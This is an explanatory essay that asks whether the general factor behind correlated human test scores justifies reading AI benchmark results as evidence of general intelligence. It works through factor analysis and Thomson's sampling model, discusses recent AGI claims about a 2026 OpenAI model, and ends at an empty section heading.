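# Do the Shared Factors Behind Human Test Scores Make AI Test Scores Evidence of General Intelligence?

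## What is the argument from human test scores to AI intelligence?

Psychologists measure intelligence by giving many people the same problems and comparing the scores. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this with a shared factor called general intelligence, or g. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take reasoning tests and professional exams, and the best of them score at or above the level of most people. Some people, including the heads of large technology companies, conclude from these results that the systems also have general intelligence. Others reply that a machine's score need not mean the same thing as a person's.

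In a matrix reasoning test, each problem is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test taker picks the shape that completes the pattern. Suppose a thirty-year-old woman and an AI model both get 34 of 36 problems right. Most people who hear her score will think she probably also has a large vocabulary and could follow a complicated contract or learn a new card game quickly, though the test covered none of these. They may be wrong about any of them, but the inference is reasonable because psychologists have more than a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Those data are about people, so whether the same inference is reasonable for the model is a separate question.

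### How human scores go together

A mental test is a set of problems with agreed right answers, which every taker attempts under the same conditions. In *Defining intelligence*, which proposes a common vocabulary for psychology and computer science, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) add that the problems in an intelligence test must be new to the taker. This distinguishes it from an achievement test, such as a bar exam.

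A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together across a group. It is 1 when the two rise together perfectly, 0 when they show no tendency to rise or fall together, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared children's sensory discrimination with estimates of their intelligence. In his first series of experiments he tested three senses and used intelligence gradings from three different people, which gave him nine correlations. If sensory discrimination and intelligence were unrelated, about half of the nine would be expected to be negative. All of them were positive, and they ranged upward from 0.25 with an average of 0.38. School subjects correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.83 for classics and French and 0.51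 even for mathematics and music.

Later researchers kept finding the same pattern with new tests and new groups. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across a population, a pattern they call the positive manifold. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation at roughly 0.45 to 0.50, which is enough for one score to predict another modestly. If scores on two tests follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, someone who outscores 98 in 100 people on one test can expect to outscore about 84 in 100 on the other, though many individuals will score well below that.

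To explain the pattern, psychologists infer latent factors, which are variables that nobody observes directly, from the correlations among observed scores. Spearman reasoned that a correlation too large for chance must reflect "something common to both series". For example, the fortunes of two men will rise and fall together if both own shares in the same stock. He said that working out what the common element in the mind was would be "a later and very different task".

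A general factor is a latent factor on which all the tests in a battery load, meaning that each test is related to it to some degree. Statisticians extract it from the correlations between test scores using factor analysis. The general factor found in people is called g, a term with two meanings. Psychometric g is a statistical summary of the correlations, while psychological g is a supposed real capacity that causes them. A researcher can compute the summary without believing that the capacity exists. According to Gignac and Szodorai, the general factor accounts for 35 to 50 per cent of the total variance in scores across many test batteries, so at least half of the variance has other sources.

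Much of the rest belongs to narrower abilities. The standard way to classify these is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, a hierarchy with three levels. The bottom level contains narrow abilities such as induction, spatial relations and reading comprehension. Narrow abilities that correlate strongly are grouped into broad ones, such as processing speed and fluid reasoning, the ability to work out unfamiliar problems. Gignac and Szodorai, following a 2018 review by Schneider and McGrew, count seventeen broad abilities. These correlate with one another at about 0.60 to 0.65, and the top level, g, represents what they share. Some psychologists leave out the top level and work with the correlated broad abilities alone. In the CHC model, a matrix test mainly measures fluid reasoning, but it also loads on g at about 0.8, as high as almost any test, which is why the woman's score of 34 out of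 36 is such good evidence of her general intelligence.

### The argument and its hidden premises

With these terms in place, the reasoning that carries people from her score to the model's intelligence comes out as five steps:

1. People's scores on diverse mental tasks correlate positively.
2. Shared latent factors, above all g, explain those correlations.
3. A person's high score on some tasks is therefore evidence that the person stands high on the shared factors, and will do well on tasks that nobody has tested.
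4. An AI system scores high on the same tasks.
5. The AI system therefore has general intelligence.

The part of the argument about people is fairly well supported. Psychologists dispute whether shared factors explain the correlations between test scores, but the prediction about untested tasks doesn't depend on the answer. If people's scores on matrix problems and vocabulary are positively correlated, a high score on one is evidence of a high score on the other, whatever causes the correlation. So the inference about people rests mostly on step 1, which is a finding about a human population. An AI system doesn't belong to that population, so the argument relies on two unstated premises to cover it.

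One assumption is that the factors apply to AI systems at all. Spearman's two investors show how this can fail. While both own the same stock, a rise in one man's wealth is evidence of a rise in the other's. Once one of them sells, the past correlation no longer helps predict what will happen next. Similarly, shared brain processes or shared schooling may link people's performance on matrix problems and contracts, but that link may be missing in an AI system built and trained differently.

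The argument also depends on the tests measuring the same thing in an AI system as in people. In a Scottish sample who took one of the standard Wechsler intelligence batteries, arithmetic scores correlated at 0.48 with vocabulary scores and loaded at 0.68 on the general factor. People need attention, memory and a grasp of the question to do well in arithmetic. A pocket calculator needs only circuits for adding, so its faultless sums give no reason to expect that it can define words.

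These premises can fail separately. An AI model might solve matrix problems much as people do, so that the test measures fluid reasoning in both, but lack whatever links fluid reasoning to people's other abilities. Its score would then accurately measure reasoning that doesn't carry over to other tasks. Another model might have some broad capacity but owe this particular score to having seen the same puzzles in training, in which case the score wouldn't be evidence of reasoning.

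A defender of the argument can fairly reply that calculators pass one test, while current models pass many different ones. The more varied the tests, the less plausible it is that a separate trick lies behind each. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. If a system has shown competence in mathematics, law, medicine and programming, the variety of the tests is the evidence for its breadth. The argument no longer uses the correlations between human test scores, which were supposed to support conclusions about tasks that nobody tested.

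### Three meanings of "general intelligence"

Another problem with the conclusion in step 5 is that people use "general intelligence" in three senses. Most often, artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a level of ability, meaning AI as capable as a human being. Other writers mean breadth, or generality, which is the range of tasks one system can do well. Psychologists mean a pattern of correlations between test scores across many test takers.

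Gignac and Szodorai proposed in 2024 to apply the psychologists' sense of general intelligence to machines. AGI would then be the variance in AI systems' performance that is shared across all the tasks. It would exist if systems that do better on verbal tasks also tend to do better on spatial ones, and likewise across a diverse set of tasks. They reject the human-level definition because psychologists observe g at every level of human ability, and because researchers have reported general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. A general factor therefore evidently requires no particular level of ability. They reject definitions based on breadth because these describe intelligence as such, without distinguishing general intelligence.

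The point about dogs and deer seems right, and it counts against equating a general factor with human-level ability. But on this usage AGI is a property of a population of systems, so no single model can have it or lack it, however capable the model is. A population of weak systems could show AGI. This property is a legitimate thing to study, but it is hardly what most people mean when they ask whether AGI has arrived.

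The five steps shift between these senses without making the change explicit. Steps 1 and 2 concern the pattern of correlations across people. Step 3 moves from that pattern to breadth, because it is a prediction about how one person will do on other tasks. Step 4 concerns level, the AI system's score compared with human scores. Step 5 is the claim that the system has breadth, usually at the human level. The only support for moving from level to breadth is the pattern that steps 1 and 2 established for people.

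Scores on two tests can correlate across AI models even when a particular model does well on one and badly on the other. The ARC-AGI series, three reasoning benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI models) from the ARC Prize Foundation, may be an example. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a small model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some drop is expected on ARC-AGI-3, because it is the first interactive benchmark in the series and its scoring also rewards using few actions. The models that lead on ARC-AGI-3, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are also at or near the top on the other two, so the three sets of scores may well correlate across models, as human scores do across people. But anyone who expected Inkling to handle an unfamiliar game well because it scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 would have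 been badly wrong.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

People have inferred general intelligence in AI from human tests for some years. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described early experiments with OpenAI's model GPT-4. They took their working definition of intelligence from a psychology editorial signed by 52 experts. After trying the model on mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, they argued that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the same model gave sensible answers to almost any question and "got a 5 on AP Bio", the top mark in an American biology exam for high school students. He said this made him feel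 that something was going to be different.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters that if people later ask when AGI began, "I think it might be about this model", and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge for themselves. The following Monday Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the chipmaker whose hardware OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived."

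AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Both had standards they could have used, however. Huang and Nvidia have defined AGI as the ability to pass professional certifications and standardized tests in many fields with top-tier scores, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* (2026). Under that definition, step 4 and step 5 are the same claim. The argument no longer needs the hidden premises, because a system with the scores has AGI by definition, but calling it AGI then implies nothing about its performance on any task outside the exams. Huang has also not kept to one standard. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 he had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was here, in reply to a question about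 whether an AI could build a technology company worth a billion dollars.

Brockman put more weight on what Astra can do at a computer. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he considered the ability to work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages a possible start of the AGI era. This is a fairly direct appeal to breadth, since a system that can operate any software can attempt a very wide range of tasks. But on launch day he also posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "saturated", meaning that a model had come so close to full marks that the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

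The result behind that post is impressive. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions, where it had only the notes it chose to keep. The testers had recruited about 500 members of the public as a human baseline. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization. But it writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

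Two Australian researchers objected to the inference in interviews with Information Age. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that the publicity around Astra moved far too quickly from particular tests to talk of an AGI era. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

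Walsh's bet draws attention to abilities that talk of factors tends to obscure. Tests of g measure how people differ, and people do not differ much in whether they can recognise their mother, follow a conversation at a noisy table or carry a cup across a room. Test designers leave such things out because nearly everyone would pass. A person with a poor matrix score can still do all of them, so much of the breadth of human ability does not depend on having a high g. When the woman of thirty gets 34 out of 36, people who hear of it assume, without noticing, that she has these ordinary abilities too. The model cannot be assumed to have them when it gets 34, so somebody has to check for each one separately.

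## How does factor analysis find a general factor?

A factor analysis with four tests and one factor is simple enough to do by hand. Working through one helps distinguish claims about the general factor that are discoveries about people from those that follow from the arithmetic.

### One factor and four tests

Suppose a large group of adults takes four tests: matrices, vocabulary, paper folding and map reading. Psychologists first put the scores on a common scale, where the group's average is 0 and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. The one-factor model then splits each score into two parts:

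xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's score on test i, and g is the person's standing on the general factor, on the same kind of scale. The loading λᵢ is the factor's weight in that test. The remainder eᵢ covers everything else that affects the score, such as a skill that helps only with folding paper or a bad night's sleep. The model's one strong assumption is that the remainders are unrelated to g and to one another.

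The correlation between two tests on this scale is the average, across people, of one score times the other. Multiplying (λᵢg + eᵢ) by (λⱼg + eⱼ) gives four terms. Three of them contain a remainder times something unrelated to it, so they average out to zero. The fourth is λᵢλⱼg², and since the average of g² is 1, what is left is

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

Two tests therefore correlate only as far as both load on the factor. If the loadings are 0.8 for matrices, 0.7 for vocabulary, 0.6 for paper folding and 0.5 for map reading, the correlations must be these:

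| | Matrices | Vocabulary | Paper folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | | |
| Paper folding | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Map reading | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A researcher has only the table of correlations and must calculate the loadings from it. To find the loading for matrices, the researcher multiplies its correlations with two other tests and divides by the correlation between those two. The other two loadings cancel, which leaves the square of the matrices loading. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, so g accounts for 64% of the variance in matrices but only 25% in map reading. Across the four tests, g accounts for an average of 43.5% of the variance, and the remainders account for the other 56.5%.

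If a woman scores 2 standard deviations above average on matrices, the best guess for her vocabulary is 2 × 0.56 = 1.12 standard deviations above average, and for her map reading 0.80. Estimating g first and then predicting vocabulary from it gives the same answer (2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for g, then 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12), so g adds nothing to a prediction from a single score.

### Checking whether one factor is enough

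The model has to reproduce six correlations with only four loadings, so it can fail to fit the data. Spearman checked the fit by splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' correlations. There are three ways to split them. If one factor explains all the correlations, each product equals the four loadings multiplied together, so the three products must be equal. In the example, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Psychologists call the differences between such products tetrad differences.

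If four subjects share only one common factor, splitting them into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations should give about the same product for each of the three possible splits. In Spearman's data on school marks, the products for classics, French, mathematics and music are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.42, close enough to make one common factor believable.

The Scottish sample from the last section doesn't pass. The two verbal tests, vocabulary and general information, correlated at 0.72, and the two spatial tests, block design and object assembly, correlated at 0.58. Each verbal test correlated at 0.45 with block design and 0.32 with object assembly. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations in each split gives 0.42, 0.14 and 0.14. All the correlations are positive, but no set of four loadings can reproduce them. The verbal tests, the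 spatial tests, or both share something besides g.

Researchers repeatedly found this as test batteries grew. Heene (2008), in *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh*, recounts that by 1932 Spearman had accepted additional "group factors", each common to some tests but not all. Heene concludes that Spearman's g does not exist. This is right if g is the only thing that different tests have in common, as Spearman first defined it. But there could still be a factor common to all tests alongside narrower ones. The CHC model includes such a factor, and it is what most psychologists now mean by g.

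### Principal components

Many studies that report a general factor calculate a principal component instead of fitting the factor model. This component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. It summarizes the observed scores and involves no claim about what produced them.

For the four tests, the first principal component has loadings of 0.83, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.65 and captures 57% of the variance, compared with 43.5% for the factor. It captures more because it summarises all the variance in the scores, including each test's remainder, the part that belongs to that test alone. Map reading's loading rises most, from 0.50 to 0.65, because three quarters of its variance is remainder. The component also reproduces the correlations less accurately, since its loadings imply a correlation of about 0.65 between matrices and vocabulary when the true figure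 is 0.56.

The two methods give the same pattern of loadings only if every test has an equally large remainder, as the statistician Radford Neal pointed out in reply to *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (dynomight, 2021). The disadvantage of factors is that a person's standing on one can only be estimated, whereas a component score can be calculated exactly. In the example, the best estimate of g from all four test scores correlates at 0.89 with g itself.

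The gap is just as large in real data. Floyd, Shands and colleagues (2009), in *The dependability of general-factor loadings*, drew many small batteries from a pool of about 40 tests taken by 1,409 American adults aged 20 to 39. The general factor accounted for about 45% of the variance under factor analysis and 56% under principal components. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, repeated the exercise with 433 people and 42 other tests and got 40% and 52%. Major also cites a survey of journal articles from 1994 to 2006 in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses used the first principal component as their g. So a percentage of variance means little unless the reader knows which method produced it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives a range of 40 to 60% for people, which is for first principal components.

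### How many factors, and which ones

Four tests always yield four components, but most are of no interest. A component's size is measured by its eigenvalue, the amount of variance it captures, with each test having a variance of 1. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2.27, 0.72, 0.59 and 0.43. Many researchers decide how many components to keep using parallel analysis. A computer repeatedly generates random scores for the same number of people and tests, with no real correlation between the tests. The researcher keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the eigenvalues of the same rank in the random data. With a large group of people, the random eigenvalues are all close to 1, so only the first component in the example is kept.

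The rule is useful but can miss a second factor. Suppose paper folding and map reading also draw on a spatial skill, which raises their correlation from 0.30 to 0.50 and leaves the other five correlations unchanged. The tetrad products are now 0.28, 0.168 and 0.168, so one factor no longer fits. But the second eigenvalue is still only about 0.7, and parallel analysis would again keep a single component. The first component's share of the variance rises from 57% to 59%, so a larger first component is not evidence that one factor is enough.

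A second factor fixes the model if it loads at 0.5 on paper folding, 0.4 on map reading and zero on the other tests, because it adds the missing 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. But other pairs of factors work too. Loadings are like coordinates on a map, with the factors as the axes. Turning the axes, which psychologists call rotation, changes every coordinate without moving any of the places. The table gives loadings for the general and spatial factors, for the same two factors turned by about 23 degrees, and for g in another model, explained below.

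| | General | Spatial | Rotated A | Rotated B | g, higher-order model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 0.80 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Vocabulary | 0.70 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Paper folding | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Map reading | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Someone who saw only the rotated columns would probably describe two abilities, one mainly behind matrices and vocabulary and the other mainly behind the spatial tests, with no dominant general factor. The rotated and unrotated columns give the same correlations. Shalizi's *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) makes the general point that any reason to prefer one set of axes has to come from outside the correlations.

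In the 1930s, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone used this freedom to build a rival theory. He turned the axes until each test loaded strongly on as few factors as possible, which he called simple structure, and found seven primary mental abilities but no general one. But the tests he used for these abilities correlated with one another, and he later allowed the factors to correlate too. In the example, if matrices and vocabulary load only on one factor and the spatial tests only on another, the two factors have to correlate at about 0.77. When factors correlate that strongly, researchers can run a factor analysis on the factors themselves, which produces g again as a more general factor above them.

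That is a higher-order model, the form the CHC hierarchy usually takes. A test's loading on g is then its loading on the broad factor multiplied by that factor's loading on g. Paper folding loads at 0.78 on the spatial factor, so if the spatial factor loads at 0.88 on g, paper folding loads on g at 0.78 × 0.88 = 0.69. *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) discusses an odd result of this multiplication. Fluid reasoning is the broad ability closest to g, sometimes so close that researchers can't tell them apart, yet the single tests with the highest g loadings tend to be those of vocabulary and knowledge. Both can be true because a vocabulary test follows its own broad ability very closely, while any one reasoning test captures only part of fluid reasoning.

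In a bifactor model, by contrast, g acts on every test directly, and group factors unrelated to g account for the remaining correlations. The general and spatial columns of the table show a bifactor solution. Both models reproduce all six correlations to within 0.01, yet paper folding's loading on g is 0.60 in one and 0.69 in the other, and matrices has its higher loading in the model where paper folding has its lower one. Four tests are too few to choose between the models (Major gives three tests per broad factor as the bare minimum), but researchers can compare how well such models fit larger batteries. Even so, a test's g loading always depends to some extent on the chosen model.

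Bifactor models also give a statistic called omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from the general factor. It is the square of the sum of the general loadings, divided by the variance of the total. In the example with the spatial skill, this is 2.6² ÷ 9.42, or 0.72. This is far above 43.5% because the remainders of different tests partly cancel when someone adds up the scores. Omega is higher for longer batteries of similar tests. Without the spatial overlap, it would be 0.75 for the four tests and 0.90 for twelve tests of the same quality. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the usual range for human intelligence batteries as the middle to high 0.80s. A total score from a long battery is thus a good measure of whatever the tests have in common.

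### What positive correlations guarantee

When all the correlations between the tests in a battery are positive, every test must have a positive weight on the first component, so finding such weights is less impressive than it may seem. This follows from the Perron-Frobenius theorem, but the main idea needs only school algebra.

The variance of a weighted sum of scores is

Σwᵢ² + 2Σwᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ

where the second sum runs over every pair of tests. The first component is the set of weights that makes this as large as possible while the squared weights add up to 1. Suppose some weights were positive and others negative. Changing the negative ones to positive would leave the squares as they were, but each pair with opposite signs would now add to the total instead of subtracting from it. So a mixture of signs can never be the best choice. In the four-test example with one factor, weights of ½, ½,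 −½ and −½ give a variance of 0.605, while four weights of ½ give 2.255. (The best possible weights, which are slightly unequal, reach 2.27.)

Krijnen (2004) proved a similar result for factors. If the correlations between tests are positive, the loadings in a one-factor model must be positive, and in hierarchical models both the loadings and the correlations between factors must be positive. The mathematics also applies to tests of physical ability. Dynomight examined the results of physical tests, from hand grip to pull-ups, taken by 619 college students in Michigan, and found no negative correlations. The first component of those results must therefore have no negative weights, regardless of the physical causes behind the scores.

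The positive manifold, the finding that scores on all the tests correlate positively, is an empirical discovery, because some tests could have correlated negatively or not at all. Once psychologists have established it, a component with all-positive weights follows mathematically, so finding one is not a further discovery. The size of the factor and the fit of the one-factor model could still have turned out differently.

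The share of variance that a general factor accounts for is closely tied to the average correlation between tests. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.45, every loading would be the square root of 0.45, about 0.67, and the factor would account for exactly 45% of the variance. In the original four-test example, the average correlation is 0.42 and the share is 43.5%. So saying that human tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average is nearly the same as saying that g accounts for 40 to 50% of their variance. This is still a real finding. In a meta-analysis of non-human animals, the average correlation between cognitive tasks was only 0.18, and a general factor drawn from correlations that low would be weak.

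Even random correlations can produce a factor as large as the one found in human test scores. Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor described 47% of the variance. In the first table he printed, it described 56%. But that table fails Spearman's check, because the products for the first four tests, which should be about equal, are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.31. Judged by the percentage alone, the table would look like better evidence for one general factor than most real intelligence batteries provide.

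Fit is the more demanding test, and the original one-factor model does not fit human data, so modern models have several factors. Even a good fit would not show that the general factor corresponds to one cause, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same correlations.

### How large and how stable the human factor is

The size of the general factor in human test scores is well established. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets in a 1993 book and arrived at the hierarchy behind the CHC model. Ilić and Gignac say the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's scores. The factor-analytic results of Floyd and of Major both fall within that range, though they used different pools of tests.

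Individual loadings are less stable. Floyd and colleagues added the same seven tests, one at a time, to different batteries of eight. A timed test of spotting matching numbers loaded at 0.70 in a battery with several other timed tests and at 0.45 in one made up mostly of language and knowledge tests. Carroll had noticed this too, and wrote that a general factor is "colored" or "flavored" by the tests that go into it. Loadings were more stable when Floyd and colleagues averaged over many varied batteries and left out principal components. Major estimated that the general factor from eight tests correlates at 0.92 with the true one, but that the factor from two tests correlates at only 0.79, which he considers too inaccurate for theoretical work.

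If a general factor depends on which tests are in the battery, two batteries might have different general factors. Some psychologists have argued that batteries share the same one because the tests' weights are similar across batteries. Heene shows that similar weights aren't enough to establish this. If two sets of tests have identical correlations within each set and none between them, their first components will have exactly the same weights but a correlation of zero. To find out whether two general factors are the same, researchers have to give both batteries to the same people.

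In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared the general factors from three batteries of 11 to 17 tests and found correlations of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.0. A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008), used five batteries that 500 Dutch seamen had taken. These included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. Leaving aside one battery, every correlation between the general factors was at least 0.95.

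Johnson and her colleagues found that the common part of one broad battery is nearly the same as the common part of another, which the positive manifold alone does not guarantee. Roughly speaking, two general factors correlate perfectly when tests from different batteries correlate with each other as strongly as tests from the same battery do. If tests correlated at 0.45 within each battery but only 0.35 across them, all the correlations would still be positive, but the general factors would correlate at about 0.78.

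These figures are for latent factors, after the model has removed each test's remainder. People's actual totals on two batteries correlate less strongly. For example, if g accounts for 88% of the variance in each total and the batteries share nothing else, the totals correlate at 0.88. General factors also match less closely when the batteries are of different kinds. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) found that the general factors from cognitive tests and school achievement tests were strongly correlated but not identical in two American samples, one of 2,520 children and teenagers and one of 4,969.

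Shalizi raises a more basic worry, that the tests are not a fair sample of mental tasks. Psychologists check a new intelligence test partly by seeing whether it correlates with the old ones, so they are unlikely to add one that doesn't to a test battery. This selection weakens any claim about all mental tasks. It can't fully explain the general factor, though, because Thurstone set out to measure separate abilities and his tests still produced a strong general factor.

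The battery left aside in the Dutch study was the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar sets of matrix problems. Its general factor had correlations as low as 0.77 with those of the other batteries. The four sets share a skill at solving matrix problems as well as g, and factor analysis of those sets alone can't separate the two.

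## Does a general factor mean a single common cause?

The four-test example started with a general factor and worked out the correlations it would produce. Researchers with real scores have to infer the cause from the correlations, and more than one cause would fit. Psychologists have four main explanations of the positive manifold. In one, people differ in a single capacity that every test draws on. The other three involve no such capacity, but a factor analysis of the scores would still yield g.

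This is why the difference between psychometric g, the statistical summary, and psychological g, the supposed capacity, matters. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) describes psychometric g as well established and psychological g as much more controversial.

### One capacity behind every test

Spearman came to think of g as a kind of mental energy that all mental work uses. Later psychologists looked for something easier to measure, such as processing speed, working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), brain size or the efficiency of neurons. On any of these accounts, people with more of the capacity do better on every test, and a test's g loading reflects how heavily it relies on that capacity.

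A single common cause is the simplest explanation, and it easily accounts for correlations between tests that have nothing obvious in common, such as matrices and vocabulary. It also implies that something in the mind or brain should correlate almost perfectly with g, but nobody has found such a thing in a century of looking. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that several of the candidates play a major part in intelligence, but psychologists don't generally accept any of them as the one cause. Brain size is one candidate, but in *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025), a defender of Spearman, gives its correlation with intelligence as only about 0.4 among adults.

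The failed search is evidence against a single capacity but doesn't rule one out, since the capacity might be hard to measure. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of a single capacity, was not entirely consistent about it. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that, in discussing whether g is unitary, Jensen argued that it may not correspond to any single process.

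### Thousands of small causes

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson published a rival explanation in 1916, after experiments with dice. He supposed that the mind contains a great many small, independent processes, which he later called bonds. Each test uses some of them. Two tests correlate because they share some of these processes, and no process has to be common to all tests.

To see how this works, suppose there are N processes, and that each varies between people independently of the others, with a variance of 1. Test i uses a random share pᵢ of them, and a person's score is the sum of the processes used. The variance of the scores is then Npᵢ. Two tests will have about Npᵢpⱼ processes in common, and only those contribute to the covariance between them. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

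rᵢⱼ = Npᵢpⱼ ÷ √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

Now take a pool of 10,000 processes, and let the four tests from the earlier example use 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of it.

| | Processes used | Also used by matrices | Correlation with matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 6,400 | | |
| Vocabulary | 4,900 | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| Paper folding | 3,600 | 2,304 | 0.48 |
| Map reading | 2,500 | 1,600 | 0.40 |

The remaining three correlations are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30. All six exactly match those produced by a general factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A factor analysis would therefore find that factor here too, with each loading equal to the square root of the test's share. In a random draw, the overlaps would differ slightly from these averages, but with 10,000 processes the correlations would usually change by less than 0.01.

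Only about 282 of the 10,000 processes are common to all four tests. They account for about 4% of the variance in matrices, whereas g accounted for 64%, so they are not the same thing as g. Most of the correlation between any two tests comes from processes that at least one of the other tests doesn't use.

Shalizi simulated a larger version of this model for *g, a Statistical Myth*. He made up 11 tests, the same number as in one of the standard Wechsler batteries. The made-up tests drew on a total of 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which went into all 11 tests. Yet a single factor described 48% of the variance in the scores of 1,000 simulated people, and the scores passed a standard check of whether one factor is enough. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new draws, a single factor described 29% of the variance on average.

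### Is g a statistical artefact?

Shalizi concludes that a large general factor is no evidence of a single cause. He compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may happen to show the right time but gives no reason to believe it. He accepts that a single capacity might exist, but argues that supporters of g have little evidence for it except the correlations between test scores, which can't show whether it exists.

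Shalizi rejects the argument, made by some supporters of g, that it must be real because it is heritable. He points out that height and the level of fat in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is too, though the sum means nothing. If genes affect each of Thomson's small processes separately, test scores will be heritable, and so will any factor that researchers compute from them. Even a few separate talents could produce a heritable general factor. Suppose verbal, spatial and problem-solving skills depended on different parts of the brain and different genes. They would still correlate if good nutrition, health and schools improved all three, and the factor at the top of the hierarchy would then measure the quality of people's upbringing.

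This logic seems right, and the table above is enough to establish it, but Thomson's model may still not be a believable account of the mind. Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised several objections, which van der Maas and colleagues summarise. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although in Thomson's model a narrow test should need only a small share of the pool. Repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards look like nearly the same task, yet the scores correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate strongly. Jensen and Eysenck also pointed to brain damage that impairs one ability and spares the rest.

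A supporter of Thomson can answer that how a task looks is a poor guide to the processes it uses. That may be true, but if researchers can't say in advance which processes a test uses, almost any pattern of correlations will fit the theory. Jensen considered the theory too vague to test directly. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) make much the same complaint in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, even though they have their own theory of overlapping processes. They add that Thomson's original model has no place for broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability. Shalizi himself says that his imaginary scores fit a single factor too well, since real batteries fail the same check.

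Tredoux argues that Thomson's bonds are g cut into pieces, because Thomson assumed a reserve of processes that can help with any test. This objection also bears on Shalizi's use of Thomson. The arithmetic partly supports Tredoux. If we add up all 10,000 processes for each person, the total correlates with the four tests at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the same as their loadings on g. Among people with the same total, the tests no longer correlate. So Thomson's model contains a quantity that behaves exactly like g.

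But this quantity is a sum, and it has none of the other properties that people expect of a capacity. Two people can reach the same total through quite different strengths. Improving one process would barely change the total, and a search for the part of the brain that produces g would fail because no such part exists. Thomson once suggested that factors might be no more real than "an index of the cost of living". Such an index is useful and can be accurate, but it doesn't cause prices to rise.

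The dispute was mostly dormant until Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) updated the sampling model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. They found that it could account for existing data as well as Spearman's model. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew and two colleagues then worked out how to fit the sampling model to test scores. They concluded that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, even though they give very different accounts of how the brain works.

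### Abilities that help one another grow

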